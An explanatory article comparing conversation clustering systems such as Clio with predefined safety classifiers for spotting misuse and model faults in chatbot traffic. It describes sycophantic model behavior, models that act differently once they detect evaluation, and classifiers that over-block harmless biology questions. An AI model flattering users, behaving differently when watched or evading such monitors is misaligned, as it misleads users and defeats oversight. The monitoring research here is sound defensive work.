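# Clustering Versus Predefined Classifiers for Finding Unexpected AI Behavior in Real Conversations

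## Finding what nobody expected in chatbot logs

Companies that run AI chatbots keep records of conversations and of agent sessions, in which a model carries out a task by itself with software tools. Staff search these records, known as traffic, for misuse and for faults in the model, using two main methods. A *predefined classifier* is a program, or a language model with a written instruction, that scores each conversation for a category chosen in advance, such as fraud. *Open-ended clustering* starts without categories. A language model summarizes the conversations, software groups similar summaries, and analysts examine what each group contains. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, uses both methods. It is less clear how much either can find that nobody was looking for.

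### Why tests and ratings leave gaps

Developers now commonly test a model before releasing it, but a test covers only a situation that somebody thought to write down. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which describes Anthropic's clustering system of the same name, makes this point about benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, adds that most tests run in controlled settings, which lack the variety of real use. A model can also answer the same prompt differently each time, so one good answer in a test does not guarantee another. Some models can detect that they are being evaluated, and may behave differently once the evaluation is over.

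In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version beforehand seemed to like it. A few expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because the other results were good. OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy for a while by then, but nobody had built a release test for it.

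Asking users for feedback doesn't solve this problem, because few of them respond. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 software developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, the developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of some 36,000 conversational turns (0.6%). One participant in the NIST workshops expected users to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

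Users who give feedback can report only what they notice, and they may like an answer that isn't good for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for instance by scripting someone's romantic messages word for word. Among the conversations users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline, so a company that relied on ratings alone would count them as successes.

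Potts and Sudhof tried to measure how many chatbot failures go unreported in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (2026). They had Claude Opus 4.6 annotate 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs from 2023 and 2024. Claude marked about 63% of them as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The failure was plain to see in 12%, and the rest were mixed.

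The 79% figure should be read with caution because most of these conversations consist of one question and one answer, so a dissatisfied user has no second message to complain in. Among longer conversations the invisible share falls to 50%, which means a company that waited for complaints would still miss about half of the failures in them. The models were also old. When Potts and Sudhof gave newer models 2,000 of the single-question prompts, failure rates dropped from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that is weak evidence because these were single answers that no user saw.

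### One conversation, two methods

In an invented example, a man asks a chatbot for a short review of the plumber who mended his boiler on a Sunday. The chatbot writes four friendly sentences, one of which praises the plumber's fair prices, though the man never mentioned prices. He says thanks and logs off.

A predefined classifier, whether simple or elaborate, looks for something people chose beforehand and reduces a whole conversation to a label or a number. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) includes string matching, off-the-shelf classifiers and language models among its methods for analyzing logs. String matching just searches for set phrases such as "I cannot help with". If a company's classifier for fake reviews gives a conversation 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the company flags only scores above 0.7, nobody looks at the conversation again.

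A classifier's *recall* is the share of true cases that it flags, and its *precision* is the share of its flags that are true cases. If 100 out of 10,000 conversations ask for fake reviews, and the classifier flags 120 conversations, of which 80 are true cases, its recall is 80% and its precision is about 67%. Lowering the classifier's threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Nobody can calculate recall without knowing how many true cases there are, and nobody has that count for a harm that no one has thought of.

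Clustering instead begins with a language model summarizing the man's conversation in one line, perhaps "user asks for a positive review of a local tradesman". This line describes one *facet*, or attribute, of the conversation. Here the facet is the task; another would be the language of the conversation. A second model turns the line into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that act as coordinates, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A *cluster* is a group of conversations whose embeddings lie close together.

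Clio and *Urania* (2025), a system that adds formal privacy guarantees, both find clusters with an algorithm called k-means. The analyst picks a number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centers among the points, assigns each point to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its group, and repeats those last two steps until the groups stop changing. A larger k generally gives narrower groups. *TraceDance* (2026), a project that builds tests from records of AI agents at work, sorted 20,000 agent sessions by subject and by type of task with k set to 20. At that setting, the plumber's review might be lost in a broad group about writing help, whereas with several thousand clusters it would probably be grouped with other reviews of tradesmen.

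A language model then gives the cluster a title. None of the steps so far determines whether anything is wrong, so an analyst has to notice the title and question it.

Either method can also use an *AI judge*, a language model asked to read and assess a transcript. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The judges pick out conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, consider whether ChatGPT did something to cause it, and write a diagnosis with quotations as evidence. OpenAI then clusters the diagnoses. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. A judge reading the plumber's review could well flag the made-up praise for his prices, but a search that starts from worsening mood would probably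 never find that conversation, because the user left happy.

Tamkin and colleagues and Sheahan both describe their aim as finding *unknown unknowns*: uses or failures that nobody had thought to look for.

### Three kinds of surprise

"Unexpected" covers findings that have little in common, and the two methods may do differently on each.

Sometimes people use the product in ways the company didn't expect. Anthropic's plain-language announcement, *Clio* (2024), lists dream interpretation and crossword hints among the clusters found. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. There may be nothing wrong in any of these conversations, but the company hasn't tested the model for them. A classifier for personal advice could count such conversations very well, but someone would first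 need a reason to build it.

Other unexpected behavior shows up only as a pattern across many accounts. One request for a plumber's review looks like a favor to a good plumber, but the same request from forty accounts, with only the plumber's name changed, looks like a business in fake reviews. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. This could be someone testing a web page, or part of a click farm that defrauds advertisers. The click is the same in both cases, so the classifier has no basis for scoring them differently. Clustering can group the forty review requests together, but it will include many honest reviews, and someone still has to check which accounts they came from.

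The model's behavior can also be unexpected. The fair prices are a small example. OpenAI found a stranger one after it released GPT-5.1, when its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, which prompted a check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included. The check found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch. People noticed the habit first, and a word count then measured it. A single mention is harmless, so a reviewer reading one transcript would have had little reason to flag it.

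Faults of this kind are particularly hard to find by clustering because they appear in the model's replies, and a summary of the user's request leaves them out. "User asks for a positive review of a local tradesman" is accurate but omits the invented prices, so grouping such summaries cannot reveal them. The analyst would have to ask for a facet that describes how the model behaved.

### Where the views part

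Much of the disagreement depends on whether the evidence lies inside one conversation or is spread over many. Sumers and colleagues object that standard classifiers reduce each interaction to a number, and a click farm can't be identified from a list of low numbers. Instead of clustering, they have a language model summarize each interaction, read the summaries together, typically hundreds from one user, and report on the whole. That report can include a harm classification, so a classifier can work across conversations if it is given more than one at a time. This method can less easily connect forty accounts that each made a single request.

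Whether a category was known beforehand often has no yes-or-no answer. OpenAI had a name for sycophancy but no release test for it. The monitor that Sumers and colleagues built had a written list of harms and an instruction to flag anything overtly harmful that the list left out. It flagged attempts to buy precursors for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover. This counts as a discovery by a system with predefined categories, although most people would recognize the harm on sight. The goblins are a harder case for such an instruction because nothing about them is overtly harmful.

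Clustering can find rare behavior if there are enough cases to form a group. Sharma and colleagues found severe risks of distorted belief in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million Claude conversations. That could still be as many as 1,500 conversations, which is enough to group. A single case of extreme misuse has no similar cases to be grouped with, and Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding one. A classifier can in principle flag a lone case, but it may also raise many false alarms. If ten conversations in a million are dangerous, and a classifier catches all ten but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it raises about 1,000 false alarms and its precision is roughly 1%.

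Someone or something then has to read what either method finds. People do this slowly, and Potts and Sudhof found that thoroughly checking even one transcript could take extensive research. Human reading also intrudes on users' privacy, so analysts on ordinary Clio runs see only titles and summaries of clusters above a minimum size. For safety investigations, Anthropic lifts the size limit, and a small number of authorized staff can trace a result to individual accounts and read the flagged conversations. Those staff deserve part of the credit when Anthropic reports that clustering exposed a group of abusive accounts.

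AI judges read faster than people, but how far to trust them is debatable. Sheahan compared three OpenAI models as judges and found that the more capable ones caught more real faults with fewer false alarms. She concluded that o1, then about a year old, had not been good enough for the job. When Potts and Sudhof gave two models the raw transcripts, the models' verdicts on whether a conversation had failed, and how visibly, matched 86% of the time. This rose to 94% when both models received the same short report of warning signs instead, but sharing a report by itself makes the verdicts more alike. Matching verdicts can also both be wrong, and when users don't notice a fault, there is often no complaint to check the verdicts against.

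## The case for clustering conversations without set categories

Supporters of clustering argue that benchmarks and red-teaming, like predefined classifiers, find only what somebody has thought to look for. Tamkin and colleagues call such testing top-down. Clio instead works from the bottom up, grouping conversations by what people typed, and analysts decide afterwards which groups matter.

People could also read the logs without set categories, but users send millions of messages a day, more than any team could read. Tamkin and colleagues add that the work is repetitive and can expose reviewers to distressing material. A language model can read a very large sample and show staff only the patterns.

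Clustering also suits a search in which the question changes. An analyst might begin by asking what people use Claude to write, look more closely at the writing clusters, and notice a large one titled "Formulaic content generation for SEO" (search engine optimization, or making web pages rank higher in search results). The analyst can then flag it for review without having suspected spam beforehand. Clio has exposed real spam networks in much this way.

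Some of the patterns would have been hard to guess. For example, Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than those in other languages to discuss elder care. Public chat logs can't replace a company's own traffic for finding such patterns, because they record different uses. In WildChat, many people wanted prompts for the image generator Midjourney, whereas coding and business tasks dominated on Claude.ai.

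### How Clio builds its clusters

An analyst first chooses the conversations, usually a random sample of Claude traffic. The analyst can narrow the sample with a text search or by having a small Claude model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it relates to US politics. If Clio picks whole conversations at random, each is equally likely to be included, but if it picks Claude's replies at random and keeps the conversation around each one, a conversation with 50 replies is roughly 50 times as likely to be included as a conversation with one.

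Next, Clio extracts facets. A simple program counts the turns. For facets that need judgment, Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, reads the conversation and answers a question, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The model is instructed to answer in at most two sentences, without names or other proper nouns, and to assume neither good nor bad faith.

The choice of question affects which conversations cluster together. A question about the user's task would place the plumber's review from the earlier example near other reviews, while one about prompting style would place it near other short requests on any subject.

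A public embedding model then turns each answer into 768 numbers. Clio embeds the short summary instead of the full conversation because, as *Urania* explains, this brings conversations with similar content closer together even if their structures differ.

Clio then groups the embeddings with k-means, which tries to make the following number as small as possible:

J = ‖e₁ − c(1)‖² + ‖e₂ − c(2)‖² + … + ‖eₙ − c(n)‖²

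Here e₁ is the embedding of the first conversation, c(1) is the center of the cluster that contains it, and n is the number of conversations. The double bars mean the straight-line distance between the two points. The algorithm squares the distance from each summary to the center of its cluster and adds up the results.

Suppose four summaries have one coordinate each, at 1, 2, 9 and 10, and k is 2. Grouping 1 with 2 and 9 with 10 puts the centers at 1.5 and 9.5. Every summary is 0.5 from its center, so J is 4 × 0.25 = 1. Grouping 2 with 9 and 10 instead would put their center at 7 and raise J to 25 + 4 + 9 = 38.

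Neither of the algorithm's two repeated steps can raise J. Assigning a summary to a nearer center shortens its distance, and moving a center to the average of its group minimizes the total squared distance to the group's members. The algorithm therefore settles on a grouping, but that grouping depends on where the centers started, and another starting point may give a lower J.

An analyst also can't choose the number of clusters, k, by minimizing J, because the lowest possible J keeps falling as k grows and reaches zero when every conversation has its own cluster. Tamkin and colleagues adjust k to the size of the dataset, and it can run to many thousands. They keep the exact values secret because a spammer could use them to work out how much traffic would escape notice. They also tried other clustering methods but found that k-means worked surprisingly well, even though conversations shade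 into one another, which makes some of the boundaries between clusters arbitrary.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words for each cluster. It receives 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest from outside it, so that it can describe what sets the cluster apart. Under its instructions, "Assist with high school math homework" is a better name than "Help with homework" because it is more specific.

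Thousands of clusters are too many to browse, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds the clusters' names and descriptions and uses k-means to group them into neighborhoods of about 40. Claude suggests broader categories for each neighborhood, removes duplicates across neighborhoods, assigns every cluster to the best-fitting category, and renames the categories to match their contents. The process repeats until only a few broad categories remain. Clio is designed to shrink the list by the same factor each time, so with three levels, 1,000 clusters would become about 100 and then about 10.

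Analysts can explore the result as a tree or as a map. The map reduces the 768 numbers to two, so that similar clusters appear near each other. Analysts can color it by how quickly each cluster is growing, how often Claude refused the request, or another facet such as language. A cluster that has suddenly grown might deserve attention even if its title is dull.

### A quiz question at three levels

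Tamkin and colleagues published several examples from WildChat, where anyone can compare the output with the original. In one, the user pasted in a quiz question about the American colonists and England.

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| User's message | A multiple-choice question about the colonists' disputes with England, ending in "(1 Point)" |
| Summary | The user wants help with multiple-choice questions about the colonies' history with England |
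| Base cluster | "Answer or create multiple-choice questions on historical and political topics" |
| Middle cluster | "Create or answer multiple-choice questions on various subjects" |
| Top cluster | "Assist with academic writing, research, and educational content development" |

The user probably copied the question from a graded quiz, since it includes "(1 Point)". The summary leaves this detail out, so no later stage can use it. The base cluster covers both answering and creating questions, so it may include both students looking for answers and teachers writing tests. An analyst worried about cheating would have to run Clio again with a question about it.

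The levels don't always get broader, either. Another WildChat user wanted to make a father character for Minecraft. The top cluster for that conversation has the same title as the base cluster, "Assist with video game development, from coding to creative design".

### Four layers of privacy

Clio's definition of private information covers small groups as well as individuals, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. When Anthropic uses Clio for research, four layers protect this information:

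1. The model that summarizes each conversation has instructions to leave out private details.
2. Clio discards any cluster that falls below an *aggregation threshold*, a minimum number of both accounts and conversations. One person who asks about a rare illness 500 times will still not produce a visible cluster.
3. The model that names and describes the clusters has instructions to omit private details as well.
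4. Another model rates each finished description for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that could identify a person or a small group.

Tamkin and colleagues measured the effect on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. They measured this using a language model and the same 1-to-5 scale as the fourth layer, so the test and the filter may make the same mistakes. The model got 98% of 1,237 test examples right, but the private details in these were fictional additions to real cluster descriptions.

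*Urania* objects that this kind of privacy depends on a model following its instructions, and a future model may follow them less well. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed, using a local copy of Clio, that an attacker could extract medical details from invented patients' chats despite all four privacy layers.

Anthropic commissioned an outside audit, described in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the clusters Anthropic was about to publish, and failed, though they did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not rule out their attack. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward.

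After the audit, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. This will make it harder to identify anyone, but it will also hide more of the small, new patterns that clustering is supposed to reveal.

The version of Clio that looks for misuse has weaker privacy protections. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that its results can be traced to individual accounts. These runs also skip the final privacy check on clusters and the aggregation threshold. They can include some traffic from developers who connect their own software to Claude, but they exclude certain customers, such as trusted organizations whose contracts bar Anthropic from retaining their data.

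The claim that clustering finds patterns without exposing anyone applies mainly to research, because stopping a spam network requires finding out who runs it. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic does not automatically ban the accounts in a cluster, since some may belong to users who have done nothing wrong.

### Accuracy and cost

Tamkin and colleagues checked the stages by hand. They compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The figure was 93% for the 100 conversations from ordinary traffic and 98% for the 100 that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged. Because the ordinary sample was so small, the true error rate for ordinary traffic could plausibly lie anywhere between about 3% and 14%.

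The main fault was that summaries of long conversations about several topics sometimes left out some of the user's requests, though they usually kept the more harmful ones. This helps a safety team looking for recognizable harm, but is less helpful for finding the unexpected, because a new request that looks harmless is more likely to be left out. Anthropic estimates that, as of May 2026, roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic, but each conversation still goes into only one cluster.

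The reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Many of these mistakes were subtle, such as a request to analyze a stock that was grouped with business case studies. Titles were accurate for 99% of clusters from ordinary traffic and 96% of clusters from flagged conversations. When a flagged cluster's title was wrong, it was usually too vague about the type of harm, the detail a safety analyst most needs. At the higher levels of the hierarchy, 97% of titles were accurate.

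These figures apply only to clusters about the topic of a conversation. Anthropic has since warned that the review did not cover how the model behaved or how the user felt, and that nobody should cite it to support clusters about either.

Clio is cheap to run. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices: $45.00 to summarize the conversations, $3.75 to name the clusters, and $0.06 to build the hierarchy. A person who spent one minute reading each conversation would need almost 1,700 hours.

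The estimate is for conversations averaging 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), with one summary each. Longer records cost more because the model has more text to process. At the same prices, 100,000 agent sessions of 10,000 tokens each would cost about $274, still very little for a large company.

### The limits that Clio's makers acknowledge

Tamkin and colleagues divide Clio's limits into two groups. *Operational* limits come from flaws in particular stages, and better models or instructions might reduce them. The model may invent something when summarizing, or misread slang, sarcasm or a reference to recent news. K-means may group conversations badly if they are unusual or fit more than one category. A title may be so broad that it hides an important subtopic, or may describe only part of a cluster. The hierarchy may put a cluster under the wrong heading.

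For these reasons, they treat clusters as leads that need checking. They also warn that Clio cannot prove a behavior is absent, so a run that finds nothing alarming is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

The *fundamental* limits are part of the design:

- Clio can't reliably determine what a user intends. Someone may lie about their purpose, or spread a harmful project over requests to several different models.
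- It analyzes only conversations, and does not show what people do with the answers.
- The privacy protections limit detail, and may remove important clusters, including some about public figures or organizations.
- The results describe people who use Claude.ai, and may not hold for other AI systems.
- It is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

According to Anthropic's 2026 guidance, two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, partly because the model words its summaries differently each time. The system may also split one topic among several clusters, and it may merge clusters that are too small to publish, even when they contain different activities. Cluster size is therefore a poor measure of how common something is.

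The titles can also make a cluster sound worse than it is. The instructions for naming clusters encourage clear descriptions of harm, and Claude tends to find fault when asked to characterize problems. For instance, it may title a cluster of ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". As a result, analysts are less likely to overlook a harmful cluster but more likely to waste time on a harmless one.

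### Clio's successors and similar systems

Clio combined existing techniques. Tamkin and colleagues name *TnT-LLM* (Wan and colleagues, 2024), *LLooM* (Lam and colleagues, 2024) and software from the company Nomic as the most closely related work. These systems group texts, for instance by embedding and clustering them, and then summarize the groups. They were designed for text in general, whereas Clio applied the approach to millions of private conversations with a major AI assistant and added the privacy layers.

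In 2025, Anthropic researchers used Clio on more than four million Claude.ai conversations to study which economic tasks people were doing with Claude's help. The system, later renamed Anthropic Insights, now has Claude answer a fixed set of questions about each conversation. It clusters the answers to open-ended questions and counts the answers to multiple-choice ones, so a single run can involve both clustering and classification.

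Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot program that opened the tool to three outside groups, at Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, and received only clusters and counts. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did not delegate work that affects others or is hard to undo. The Stanford group found that people delegated such work in over half of the conversations.

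The pilot also showed how much the results depend on a question's wording. The outside groups first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations behind each cluster. Some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude traffic, where nobody could check the original conversations. Anthropic withheld one entire set of results from the Oxford group because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading descriptions.

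Anthropic used the tool again before the US elections of November 2026, on 250,000 conversations from a single week. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and that only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. These figures measure subjects Anthropic already had in mind, so they don't show that the tool discovered anything unexpected.

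Google has at least two related systems. Urania, from Google Research, offers *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect what the system publishes. If M is the system, x is a set of conversations, and x′ is the same set with one conversation added or removed, then for every possible group of outputs E:

Pr[M(x) is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) is in E] + δ

Pr means probability, and the analyst chooses the small numbers ε and δ. With ε = 1 and δ close to zero, adding or removing one person's conversation can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. An outsider who sees the result therefore learns little about whether that conversation was in the data.

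To protect privacy, Urania adds random noise to the cluster centers, cluster sizes and keyword counts. A model then describes each cluster from its most frequent keywords, without seeing the conversations. Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* points out that the privacy guarantee holds even if a model fails to remove private details.

This protection makes surprises harder to find. The keywords come from a prepared list, which had about 200 entries in some of Urania's versions. The software can build the list from the conversations, but it includes a word for a new use only if that use is fairly common. Annamalai and colleagues also note that Urania covers fewer topics well, even with weak privacy settings.

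Google has used Urania on real traffic. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026) studied 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini, Google's chatbot, to make or edit images. The researchers used Urania to suggest categories, then sorted the conversations into five broad ones. They excluded clusters with fewer than 50 conversations.

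A second tool, OCTO, organizes large collections of text such as chatbot conversations. According to Google's *Understanding the AI economy*, the company uses OCTO for its research on AI in the economy. The project's first report, *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), drew on 15 million interactions. Annamalai and colleagues could not tell whether the system writes free-form summaries, as Clio does, or only assigns labels from a list.

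Microsoft's system for studying medical conversations has been described as very similar to Clio. OpenAI instead used five classifiers, each with up to 333 predefined labels, for its published research on how people use ChatGPT. OpenAI does use clustering to group its AI judges' diagnoses.

Independent programmers have also copied Clio. *Kura* is a simple open-source version. Phylliida (2025), in *Local LLM Version of Anthropic's Hierarchical Conversation Clusterer*, released another that runs on a user's own computer and published its results for about 400,000 WildChat conversations. Because those logs are public, readers can open the conversations in a cluster and check whether its title fits.

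## The case for classifiers built for known harms

Clustering misses single cases of extreme misuse. It is also slow, because the conversations in a cluster are usually over by the time an analyst reads its title. Both problems are reasons to use predefined classifiers. The gravest harms a chatbot could contribute to, such as biological weapons and the sexual abuse of children, are already known, so a company's task is to catch each case, preferably before the model has helped.

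A company can sometimes search for material that someone has already identified. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes comparing hashes (digital fingerprints) of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. OpenAI (2025) uses a classifier from Thorn and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation to detect such material.

A classifier can also act during the conversation. Anthropic runs several at once, each built to detect a specific type of harm. If one detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop Claude from responding at all. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming,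 the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check decides whether to block the reply or let it continue.

Classifiers can cover all traffic, so even a single dangerous request can get a score. OpenAI's misuse monitor for Astra scans messages in every conversation, and Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens. Clio, by contrast, usually takes a sample and, in research runs, discards small clusters.

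### From a written policy to an action

To build a classifier for the fake reviews in the earlier example, a company would first write a policy. It might prohibit reviews of businesses the writer has never used, and allow help with wording a real customer's opinion. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls such a policy a constitution. Its constitution for chemical weapons lists harmful subjects, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. Without the harmless list, the classifier would be more likely to block ordinary questions.

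Next, the company needs examples. People can collect and label thousands of them by hand, but this takes time and may be impossible for a harm that has rarely occurred. Sharma, Tong and colleagues instead had a language model write example requests and replies based on the constitution. They translated and paraphrased these for variety, and added harmless queries collected from contractors.

A carelessly trained classifier may learn to react to particular words. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a downloadable classifier and addresses this problem by pairing each type of harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject and in similar words. For fake reviews, "write five stars for a restaurant I've never been to" might go with "write five stars for the restaurant I went to last night". Both requests contain "five stars", so the classifier has to learn what the user is trying to do to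 tell them apart.

Training then adjusts the model until its scores fit the labels. The classifier that Sharma, Tong and colleagues built for Claude's replies has to judge a reply before it is complete, so after every token it predicts whether the whole reply will turn out to be harmful. Training tries to minimize:

L = λ × N + ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T

T is the number of tokens in the reply, and ℓ₁ is the penalty for the prediction after the first token. If the classifier gives the reply a score of p, the penalty is −ln(p) when the reply is harmful and −ln(1 − p) when it is harmless. For a harmful reply, a score of 0.9 therefore gives a penalty of about 0.1, while a score of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3. N is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, and λ sets its weight. Including N helps prevent overfitting. Once the classifier is running, the system cuts off the reply at the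 first token whose score exceeds the threshold.

A company can give a general-purpose model a written instruction instead of training a classifier. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tried this first, but found that training let them correct weaknesses systematically and could make the classifier much cheaper to run.

Finally, the company decides how to act on each result. HaloGuard returns a verdict, the most likely category and a confidence score. The company can then allow the request, block it, log it, or pass it to a larger model or a person. Each category can have its own threshold, so a company can flag weapons more readily than fake reviews.

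### Moving the threshold

The table below extends the earlier invented example, in which 100 out of 10,000 conversations ask for fake reviews.

| Threshold | True cases caught | True cases missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 91% |
| 0.7 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 92 | 8 | 208 | 31% |
| 0.3 | 98 | 2 | 902 | 10% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 catches 12 more fake reviews and adds 168 false alarms, or 14 for each extra catch. Lowering it again, from 0.5 to 0.3, adds about 116 false alarms for each extra catch.

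Where to stop depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If the score is an accurate probability, the company should flag anything that scores above:

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.01, and the company should accept many false alarms. A threshold that low would be unreasonable for classifying restaurant reviews, but Anthropic reasons in roughly this way about biological weapons.

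When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model instead. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this extra caution a "safety margin". The cybersecurity classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. A better classifier can reduce both false alarms and missed dangerous requests, whereas moving a threshold reduces one by increasing the other. But Anthropic gave no figure for missed dangerous requests, and said only that the new version still generally caught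 dangerous requests.

OpenAI reports results from SecureBio, an outside organization that tested Astra together with its safeguards. The combined system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

Users can complain about a false alarm only if they know it happened. Fable 5 also had safeguards against using it to develop advanced language models, and Anthropic at first hid these safeguards from users. Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologized, made them visible, and warned that false positives might increase as it refined its classifiers for new threats.

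### Comparing months and models

Clio's clusters vary from run to run, so a cluster may have grown since last month only because Clio grouped the conversations differently. A classifier with a fixed threshold applies the same test each time.

Its *flag rate*, the share of conversations it flags, is not the same as *prevalence*, the share that really contain the behavior. The two are related as follows:

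flag rate = recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations that the classifier flags. At a threshold of 0.7, the fake-review classifier has a recall of 80%, a false-alarm rate of about 0.4% and a flag rate of 1.2%. Together, these rates give the correct prevalence of 1%. If the flag rate rises by a third to 1.6% the next month, prevalence has risen by half to about 1.5%.

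This calculation works only if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, and they may change if users start to phrase their requests differently. The company would have to label a fresh sample from time to time to check whether they have.

Comparing two models also requires giving them the same work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of its coding agent. In it, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores from different system cards, because its policies, graders and test data change. Similarly, a company that retrains its classifier cannot reliably compare its monthly figures unless it can run the new version on the old conversations.

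### How well current classifiers perform

Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, set the pattern for trained moderation models. It is a language model trained to sort requests and replies into a fixed list of risks. WildGuard followed in 2024 and focuses more on attempts to trick a model and on whether the model refuses. Both are used mainly as baselines for newer systems.

Researchers usually compare classifiers by their *F1 score*, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR ÷ (P + R). At a threshold of 0.7, the fake-review classifier scores about 73%. The table shows F1 scores on two public tests, OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset and ToxicChat, which contains users' messages to a chatbot.

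| System | Type | OpenAI dataset | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Fixed list of risks | 73.5% | 51.3% |
| WildGuard | Fixed list of risks | 72.1% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | Fixed list of risks | 68.8% | 68.9% |
| HaloGuard 1.0 (0.8B) | Trained from a constitution | 83.7% | 83.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Reads a policy at the time of use | 82.9% | 79.3% |

The first four rows come from HaloGuard's makers, who had an interest in the result. The last row comes from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), which used OpenAI's own policies. The small gaps between the bottom two rows therefore mean little.

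Newer versions of a classifier aren't always better. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 took 62 milliseconds per item and scored 65.5% on requests, while the older and smaller Llama Guard 3 took 29 milliseconds and scored 68.8%.

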